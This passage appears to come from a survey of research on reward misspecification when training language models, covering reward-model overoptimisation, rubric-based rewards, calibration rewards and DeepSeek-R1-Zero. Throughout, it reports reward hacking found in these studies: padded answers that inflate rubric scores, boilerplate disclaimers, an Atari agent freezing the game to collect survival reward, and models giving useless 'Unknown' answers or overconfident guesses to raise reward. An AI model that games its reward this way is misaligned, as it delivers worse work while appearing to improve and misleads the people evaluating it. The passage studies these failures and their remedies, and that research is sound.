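With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. More preference data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given distance from the starting policy, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

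Their result on policy size differs from Pan and colleagues'. A 6-billion-parameter language model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't overoptimise more. Both peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the learned and gold rewards. They compared only two sizes, but the difference makes sense if size matters mainly when it gives an agent new strategies. Both language models could already write a wide range of answers, whereas small traffic networks apparently couldn't learn to block the slip road.

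*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

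In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It varied the number of preference comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40 per cent over that 500-fold range. The safe distance from the starting model also grows slowly, roughly with $\log M$, so collecting ten times as many comparisons doesn't let a developer safely move the model ten times as far. These experiments selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, and did not train a new policy.

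### Errors that speed up learning

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward can differ from the true reward and still be better to train on. Their argument concerns policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, which repeatedly adjust a model to raise its average reward.

In the simplest setting, each output has a score, called a logit, that determines its probability. Training raises the logit at a rate equal to the output's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The logit of a common output with a decent reward can therefore grow much faster than that of a rare output with an excellent reward.

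In one simulation, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1. Suppose the starting model produces the best output 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 10 per cent of the time. The average reward is then −0.80. The logit of the mediocre output grows at a rate of 0.16, nearly nine times as fast as that of the best output, which grows at 0.018. Once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output, training stalls because there is little variation left for it to act on.

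If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the average reward falls to −0.98, the mediocre output's logit starts to shrink, and probability moves directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

The theorem requires the mediocre output to be better than the starting average and every other output except the best to be worse than that average. The best output must also start much rarer than the mediocre one, and training on one output must not directly change the logits of the others. The theorem assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, whereas real training uses many prompts and estimates gradients from samples. If the best and mediocre outputs are similar enough that learning one helps with the other, the mediocre one need not hinder learning the best one.

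The proxy in the theorem still ranks the best output first. Shang and colleagues agree that a proxy that rewards a bad output more than the best one can lead to reward hacking. Leaving out a quality could be beneficial in their sense if the mediocre outputs earned most of their reward from that quality and the best output still ranked first without it. The pandemic proxy meets neither condition, and ignoring political cost made it rank a worse policy first.

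In an experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B, each answer had to satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, giving half marks for each constraint met sometimes taught the model only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. In other cases, half marks worked and the stricter reward failed. Shang and colleagues also used their theory to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. Their measure usually predicted the results better than the standard one, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4, so the theory is still a weak guide to choosing a reward.

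The same mechanism applies to the earlier example about summaries. Under the formula for the ideal policy, summary D becomes the most likely output once the pressure is high enough. But under the gradient rule, C's logit at first grows more than a hundred times as fast as D's, because the starting model writes C 200 times as often. The model could therefore produce unclear summaries for a long time during training before it switched to the clear one.

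### Whether abler optimisers do more harm

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers rewards that judge only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its proxy reward. Under the paper's conditions, almost any fixed proxy leads such an agent to catastrophe unless the designer has put an enormous amount of information into the proxy. Random or simple behaviour is safe in its model because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

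In a simple version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can bring about only some of them. The designer doesn't know in advance which ones, so the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be within reach. The information it needs, in bits, is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{safe with probability } v \,\|\, \text{safe with probability } s\big)$$

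where $p$ is the chance that a given outcome is attainable, $s$ is the share of outcomes that are safe, and $v$ is how often the designer wants the agent to end up in a safe one.

The size of this minimum depends on the inputs. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable and the designer wants safety half the time, the minimum is about 4 million bits, a small file of half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

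The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome carries no information about the true reward of any other, so a designer who learned that one blackout was bad would not know whether the next one was. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. They argue that the number of groups could still be huge. But people and trained reward models do generalise between quite different cases, and the conclusion depends more on how well they do this than on what the theorem proves.

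They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. If some of the policies that look equally good to an uninformed designer are in fact better than others, then for any limit on the proxy's information, some proxy within that limit does better than no information at some level of optimisation pressure. Too little pressure wastes the proxy, and too much leads to catastrophe. Gao and colleagues measured curves with roughly this shape.

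The argument about catastrophe is compatible with the finding that some errors speed up learning, because they concern different questions. Shang and colleagues study how quickly training reaches a good output that the proxy already ranks first, while Marklund and colleagues study what an agent does when it can reach almost anything and the outcome ranked first is probably bad. Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong rewards for outputs hardly affect training for a limited time if those outputs are rare enough. In the simplest case, the highest probability the proof allows for those outputs becomes about 22,000 times smaller with each extra unit of training time. This bound is probably pessimistic, but errors that are harmless in a short run could become harmful if training continues.

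So greater ability can help or do harm, depending on whether the high-scoring outputs it makes possible are good or bad. Both happened in the Atari game under the proxy that penalised shooting. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which raised their game score even though they shot less. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, and they collected the survival reward without playing the level.

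## Language models rewarded by checklist

The obvious way to fix an omitted quality is to add it to the reward. For open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, developers often try to do this with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet. A rubric can cover far more than a count of closed tickets, but it can still leave qualities out.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

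Somebody, usually another language model, first writes a rubric for each prompt and gives every criterion a weight. The model in training then writes several answers, and the judge model goes through the rubric for each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Training with GRPO or a similar algorithm proceeds as with any other reward.

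*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints the rubric for a simple medical question: at what age do children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation? Two sentences are enough to answer it. The injury is most common between 1 and 4 and peaks at 2 to 3. But the rubric has 16 criteria. Two favour a brief answer that keeps to the subject. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice.

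If all 16 criteria have equal weight, a two-sentence answer that gives both age ranges and one of the medical names meets 6 of them and earns about 0.38. A long answer that includes everything on the list but fails both brevity criteria meets 14 and earns about 0.88, so the rubric gives brevity too little weight. It also has no criterion for general accuracy, so a false remark about the elbow joint would not lower the score.

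### Faulty judging and missing qualities

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied what such rewards do to a model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, which also contains the elbow example. Each run went through its prompts five times, with 16 answers per prompt.

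In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but played no part in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects.

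With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39 per cent of these at first and 65 per cent by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. In a typical error, the judge gave full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer contained only one part. A perfect judge would remove this problem, so it comes from measurement error rather than from a quality missing from the reward.

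To find out what the rubrics left out, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to rate answers to 500 medical prompts on a scale of 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics. The answers came from the original model and from the final version trained with the better judge. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
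|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answer 85.8 per cent of the time when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer 78.4 per cent of the time. By the ratings made without the rubric, the answers got worse after training, and even the strongest judges would have missed the decline if they had looked only at the rubric score.

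Overall quality still fell less with the better judge. In a comparison of all four runs, which gives slightly different figures, it fell in medicine by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Judging errors may also explain some of the remaining decline, since GPT-OSS-120B still credited criteria that the whole panel rejected.

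### Why rewarding content lowers other qualities

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what they required. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, accounted for 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that reward an answer for being free of errors or unwanted material accounted for 8.6 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that people can list what a good answer should mention, but can hardly list all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or subtly false.

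Such a reward favors longer answers, because they have more chances to include the items on the list and the extra length is penalized little or not at all. Over the medical run with the better judge, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of criteria about errors and unwanted material fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, length had a correlation of 0.53 with meeting content criteria and about zero with meeting the others.

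The extra length directly accounts for the falls in conciseness and relevance. The fall in factual correctness may also be partly due to length, because the rating depends on the number of errors. A score of 5 means one or two wrong claims, and 3 means three or four. An answer nearly three times as long will therefore tend to score lower even if the same proportion of its claims are wrong. The correlations are consistent with this. Answers that met more of the content criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed (−0.01). The model seems to have made more claims without each one being more likely to be wrong, but a patient could still act on one of the additional errors.

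Rewarding answers for meeting content criteria can also fail to improve the quality those criteria are meant to represent. After training, answers met 60.4 per cent of the criteria about safety disclaimers, up from 25.6 per cent, but their safety rating fell slightly. A standard line about consulting a doctor meets such a criterion without making the rest of the advice safer.

These results are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They did one run for each combination of subject and judge, and none with a rubric that gave more weight to errors and padding. The experiment therefore shows a decline from the starting level, but not how much of that decline a fuller rubric would have prevented.

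### How far to trust the graders

The three panel models agreed on the direction of the changes. Their estimates of the fall in overall quality ranged from 0.74 to 1.39 points, and each preferred the original model on between 68 and 73 per cent of prompts. But all three used the same grading instructions, which required a lower score for an answer with many items and several errors than for a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but the result for overall quality partly depends on it. Someone who wanted thorough background reading might prefer the longer answers.

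The evidence on agreement with people is more limited. Medical and science experts had marked criteria as met or unmet in answers to 100 prompts in each subject, making about 3,200 judgements per subject. Against these labels, the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. Human graders agree with each other about as closely on similar tasks. However, the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the rubrics came from elsewhere. The test also covered only single criteria, and the researchers did not compare the 1-to-7 ratings with people's. The loss of conciseness is the most secure result because it can be checked by counting characters. The finding that overall quality fell depends more on the graders' judgement.

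On HealthBench the pattern was the same but weaker. Of the 718 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, the panel without the rubric preferred the original model on 57 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 per cent of their weight to errors and unwanted material. That can't explain the smaller falls in the ratings, because the panel rated the answers without seeing any rubric and the model had trained on the RubricHub criteria. A more likely reason is that the answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

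The score on the doctors' own rubrics rose from 0.21 to 0.31. A developer who looked only at this benchmark would report a large improvement, although the panel without the rubric rated the same answers slightly worse overall. Both results can be correct, since the doctors' rubrics also mostly list things to include.

### Stopping early and dropping criteria

One response to these problems is to stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need an expensive panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, this gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's rubric score peaked. The gap can't be used to detect missing qualities, though, because it measures only how far the model has absorbed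 the rubric. In the medical run with the better judge, it kept shrinking to the end.

Yang and colleagues instead remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same shortened rubric, so the rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, earns a reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

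They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them on new questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the largest model's score on science questions peaked at 67.5 per cent and then averaged 50.4 late in training, a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured for learned rewards. Dropping about half the criteria raised the late average to 57.4. On medical questions, it rose from 28.2 to 30.1. Peak scores changed much less, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. A developer able to check the science run without dropout using the stronger judge, and stop it at its peak, would have ended with a higher score than the late average with dropout.

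The smaller gains are also uncertain. Most results come from single runs, but the 4-billion-parameter model had two runs on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. The first averaged 26.2 per cent late in training, compared with 23.2 per cent without dropout. The second showed no gain, averaging 23.1 per cent.

Dropout addresses faulty judging and fixed shortcuts, but it can't make the reward measure a quality that the criteria leave out. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, random dropout changes only the overall size of the average reward signal. If no criterion penalises padding, no subset of the criteria will either. Their stronger judge also graded by rubric, so the test could miss a decline in any quality missing from its rubrics. When they dropped about 60 per cent of the criteria, the medical score fell to 27.7, slightly below the run without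 dropout. They suggest that the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality, in which case dropout had itself created omissions.

### Revising the rubric during training

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) also focus mainly on faulty judging. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70 per cent.

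Their method therefore has the judge give three scores on each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails, and it rewrites vague ones. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". These revisions may clarify a requirement but not add one, so they can't add a quality that the rubric left out.

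Another part of the reward does address such qualities. The method multiplies the rubric score by

$$\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where $Q$ is the lowest of three scores between 0 and 1, for relevance, coherence and concision. A padded answer with a concision score of 0.2 keeps only 60 per cent of its rubric score, however many criteria it meets. Mahmoud and colleagues' reward had no general charge of this kind for padding. Unfortunately, Fan and Yoon kept this factor in every variant they tested, so its own effect is unknown.

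The full method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, from 70.0 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 76.8 per cent. But DAPO, another training algorithm, reached 76.6 per cent without these repairs, so the improvement over GRPO in these runs doesn't establish that a developer needs a revised rubric to get it.

### Finding the gaps before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair most directly aimed at missing qualities. Before training, one language model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious defect. Another model checks that the defect is real, and the system then revises the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion. A reviewer model must approve the revision. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops sooner if three in a row bring no change.

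In one example, a user asks about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names the right city. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The fix is to add a check for the false location. This is an omission in the strict sense, because even a perfect judge would have given that answer full marks under the old rubric.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time on average. Rubrics that a model had written in a single pass did so 70.1 per cent of the time, and the best rival method 74.0 per cent. The average number of criteria hardly rose (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests), so longer lists don't explain the improvement.

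*Rubric Armor* then reports training three models on 2,000 real user queries. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and can adjust for length. On the length-adjusted measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 28.9 per cent of comparisons before training, 30.2 per cent after training with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6 per cent after training with repaired ones. The two training runs differed only in their rubrics, so the repairs probably helped. But the repairs sharpened vague criteria as well as adding missing ones, so the additions may not account for the whole difference. The paper describes its evidence on reward hacking as indirect because it measured overall win rates and not the individual qualities that the first rubrics had left out.

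Training with the unrepaired rubrics in this experiment slightly improved the model, even after adjusting for length, whereas the model in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run got worse. The difference may be because a rubric with four or five criteria rewards padding less than one with about 26, the average in the medical sample. The two experiments also differed in their questions, graders and amount of training, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

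### Giving one quality more weight

A simpler possible fix is to give more weight to whichever quality is suffering. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested this in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, using a reward that already covered every quality in question. Their models turned written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it followed the rules of the notation), readability, and its match with a reference diagram. An invalid diagram usually received −1.

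The researchers compared a reward that weighted the three scores equally with rewards that gave one score 60 per cent of the weight and the other two 20 per cent each. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had first learned the task from examples. The scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Reward | Syntax | Readability | Match | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
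| No reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on match | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Each quality scored lower when it had extra weight than when all the weights were equal. With 60 per cent of the weight on syntax, the syntax score fell below its level before reinforcement learning. Rombach and colleagues conclude that giving a quality extra weight does not improve it and that equal weights are the safest default.

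Their full results are more mixed. They also trained Qwen 2.5 14B, and they trained both models again without the initial training on examples. In six of the twelve comparisons, the average score for the favoured quality was higher than under equal weights, and in the other six it was lower. For example, when Qwen had the initial training, extra weight on readability raised its average readability score from 0.923 to 0.946.

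Chance may explain much of this. The researchers computed the equal-weight reward with two programs that should give identical results. For Llama without the initial lessons, one run ended with a syntax score of 0.839 and 39 valid diagrams, and the other with 0.664 and 88. The difference between these two runs is larger than most of the differences between rewards.

A little algebra also suggests that the falls don't come from a conflict between the qualities. If $s$, $r$ and $m$ are the scores for syntax, readability and match, then

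$$0.6s + 0.2r + 0.2m = 0.6\left(\frac{s+r+m}{3} + \frac{2}{3}s\right)$$

The training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so the factor of 0.6 outside the brackets has almost no effect. The reward is then effectively the equal-weight reward plus a bonus for syntax. The best possible policy for this reward can't have worse syntax than the best policy for equal weights, provided that an invalid diagram counts as −1 on syntax too. If it did, switching to the equal-weight policy would raise the bonus without lowering the rest. Llama's syntax score therefore seems to have fallen because training failed to find a good policy, which fits the researchers' description of a model that collapsed into a narrow, low-quality way of drawing diagrams.

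## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

Unlike rubrics, which try to cover many qualities at once, the usual reward for training a language model to reason covers only whether the final answer is correct. A program compares the model's answer with the known answer and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This reward has worked very well in mathematics, but it leaves out how accurately the model reports its confidence and whether a person can follow its working. Both qualities have declined in models trained this way, apparently for different reasons.

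### What a guess earns

Suppose a model's best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the reward favours guessing.

Suppose GRPO draws ten replies to this question: nine guesses, one of them right, and one "I don't know". The rewards have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The correct guess gets an advantage of +3, and each wrong guess gets about −0.33, as does the honest "I don't know". The nine guesses therefore average about +0.04.

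Stated confidence is different because it doesn't affect the reward. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the stated confidence is 60 or 99 per cent. Confidence can still rise during training if the model's more confident replies to a question are also right more often, because confidence then has a positive covariance with the reward.

### A penalty for misplaced confidence

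Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a reward that counts confidence as well. The model answers a question and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The term after the minus sign is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

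$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest when $q$ equals $p$, and its value there is $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

For the guess with a 10 per cent chance, the average rewards are:

| Reply | Correct answers only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
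| "I don't know", 0% confident | 0 | 0 |
| Guess, 10% confident | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Guess, 50% confident | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Guess, 100% confident | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The penalty encourages the model to label its guesses as guesses. It doesn't discourage guessing, because a labeled guess still receives slightly more reward than an abstention.

### Confidence before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs with the necessary facts. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. In the correctness-only run, the model stated its confidence only in the tests, when the researchers asked for it.

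| | Before training | Correct answers only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other datasets** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.50, stated confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

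The paper's summary is that ordinary training hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA the calibration error fell. The other figures help explain this, as the correctness-only model had apparently learned to report almost full confidence in every answer. A model that always reports 100 per cent confidence has an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error equal to its failure rate. The correctness-only model fits this description on HotpotQA (63.0 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37) and on the other datasets (53.9 per cent and 0.46).

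Calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence before training can't have been above about 93 per cent on either group of questions. Training therefore raised it by roughly 7 points or more. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, which more than offset the extra confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse. The results were similar after correctness-only training on 15,000 mathematics problems, with calibration error falling from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics but rising from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere.

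Compared with the Brier run, the model rewarded only for correctness was less than one point more accurate on HotpotQA but had about twelve times the calibration error. Telling that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Questions with and without the evidence

Tan, Lin and colleagues compared 13 reward functions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). Their models stated a confidence in every training reply, even when it didn't affect the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 3B on their modified version of HotpotQA, in which none, one or both of each question's relevant sources had been removed. The average confidences were calculated from the published accuracy and bias figures.

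| | Before reinforcement learning | Correct answers only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both sources kept** | | | |
| Accuracy | 44% | 63% | 63% |
| Average confidence | 91% | 99% | 63% |
| Calibration error | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| **Both sources removed** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12% | 21% | 20% |
| Average confidence | 72% | 94% | 34% |
| Calibration error | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| **All questions** | | | |
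| Accuracy | 28% | 42% | 42% |
| Average confidence | 81% | 97% | 48% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The contrast between 0.36 and 0.04 applies only to the easiest third of the questions, where the model had everything it needed. The correctness-only model was much worse calibrated when both sources were missing. Its stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, but it was right about a fifth of the time. Calibration clearly worsened on these questions, with the error rising from 0.60 to 0.74 even though accuracy improved.

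The effect was smaller in a newer model, Qwen 3 4B. Correctness-only training raised its average confidence from 75 to 81 per cent, and AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.74. As before, the reward didn't depend on confidence, so leaving confidence out of the reward doesn't by itself determine how much it changes.

Tan and colleagues also had a judge model count how often Qwen 3 4B declined to answer. The figures below are for questions with both sources removed.

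| Per 100 replies | Before | Correct answers only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 11 | 21 | 19 |
| Abstentions | 27 | 6 | 25 |
| Wrong answers | 62 | 73 | 56 |

Training that rewarded only correct answers almost eliminated abstentions and increased both right and wrong answers. Per hundred replies, the model trained this way abstained 19 fewer times than the other trained model and gave about 2.5 more right answers. If the extra attempts account for the whole difference in accuracy, about one in eight of them succeeded, close to the 10 per cent guess in the example. Grading with a different judge model produced higher abstention counts in every case but the same pattern.

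### Rewarding calibration alone

Leaving correctness out of the reward is even worse, because a model can then get a higher reward by giving wrong answers. Suppose the reward is just the Brier penalty, $-(q-c)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the average reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is about −0.23 when $p$ is 63 per cent. If the model gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states zero confidence in it, the reward is 0.

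Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with this reward on four datasets, and its accuracy fell below 0.1 per cent on all of them. Qwen 3 4B, which they trained on two of the datasets, got no more than 1 per cent right. Towards the end of training, the smaller model might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Although its answers were useless, it was almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of about 0.005.

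A reward that counts both qualities can cause the same problem if it weights calibration too heavily. Multiply the Brier penalty by $k$, and an honest model earns

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

For very small $p$ this is roughly $(1-k)p$, so with $k$ above 1, an answer with a small chance of being right earns less than a deliberate failure. With $k = 2$, deliberate failure earns more whenever the chance of being right is below one half. Damani and colleagues chose $k = 1$, the largest weight that avoids this.

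In the experiments, a weight of 2 lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy from 63 to 53 per cent on questions with both sources, and from 21 to 10 per cent on questions with neither. The relative loss was larger on the harder questions, as the formula predicts. Accuracy fell to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but hardly changed on BigMath, an easier set. The formula shows when giving up would yield a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to do so during training.

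In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out a practical weakness even at a weight of 1, where a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. They therefore tried a weight of one third, and also a reward that keeps every right answer at least one point above every wrong one.

Kalai and colleagues propose another remedy, which penalises wrong guesses directly. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t$ at one half, a wrong answer scores −1 and the 10 per cent guess has an expected score of −0.8. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging this scheme over different thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence under which a model never gains by failing deliberately.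 The exam-style penalty and the Brier penalty are therefore closely related.

### A bad report or lost knowledge

A model that always claims certainty could have lost the ability to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones or stopped reporting the difference. Damani and colleagues' results mostly suggest the latter for HotpotQA. The probability that the correctness-only model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right had a calibration error of only 0.07. In mathematics, however, the answer probability was almost useless (an AUROC of 0.52), although the separate model still did well.

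Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured a model's confidence from the agreement among its answers, rather than by asking the model to state it. They sampled several answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Confidence is 1 if all the answers agree and 0.5 if they divide equally between two meanings. They tested three models on HotpotQA and three other datasets, before and after training the models on HotpotQA with a reward only for correct answers.

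| | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 |

Training barely affected calibration by this measure. For Qwen, this may be because training had little effect overall, as its HotpotQA accuracy rose only from 24 to 26 per cent. The Llama result is more informative because that model's accuracy rose from 19 to 31 per cent.

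A correctness reward could also make this kind of confidence less reliable. Yu and colleagues point out that wrong answers all earn 0 whether or not they agree, so a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer and appear sure of it. They add a reward for right answers that agree and wrong answers that disagree. They warn that this reward can't replace the one for correctness, because a model can earn it while its accuracy stagnates or falls.

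### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes the best-known case of unreadable reasoning. The company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One part of the reward checked the final answer, and the other checked that the model put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither part measured how readable the reasoning was.

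Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. But DeepSeek reported that the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek gave no readability score for the starting model, so there is clearer evidence that the reasoning was hard to read than that it had become harder to read.

DeepSeek first trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then added a *language-consistency reward*, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek said the reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

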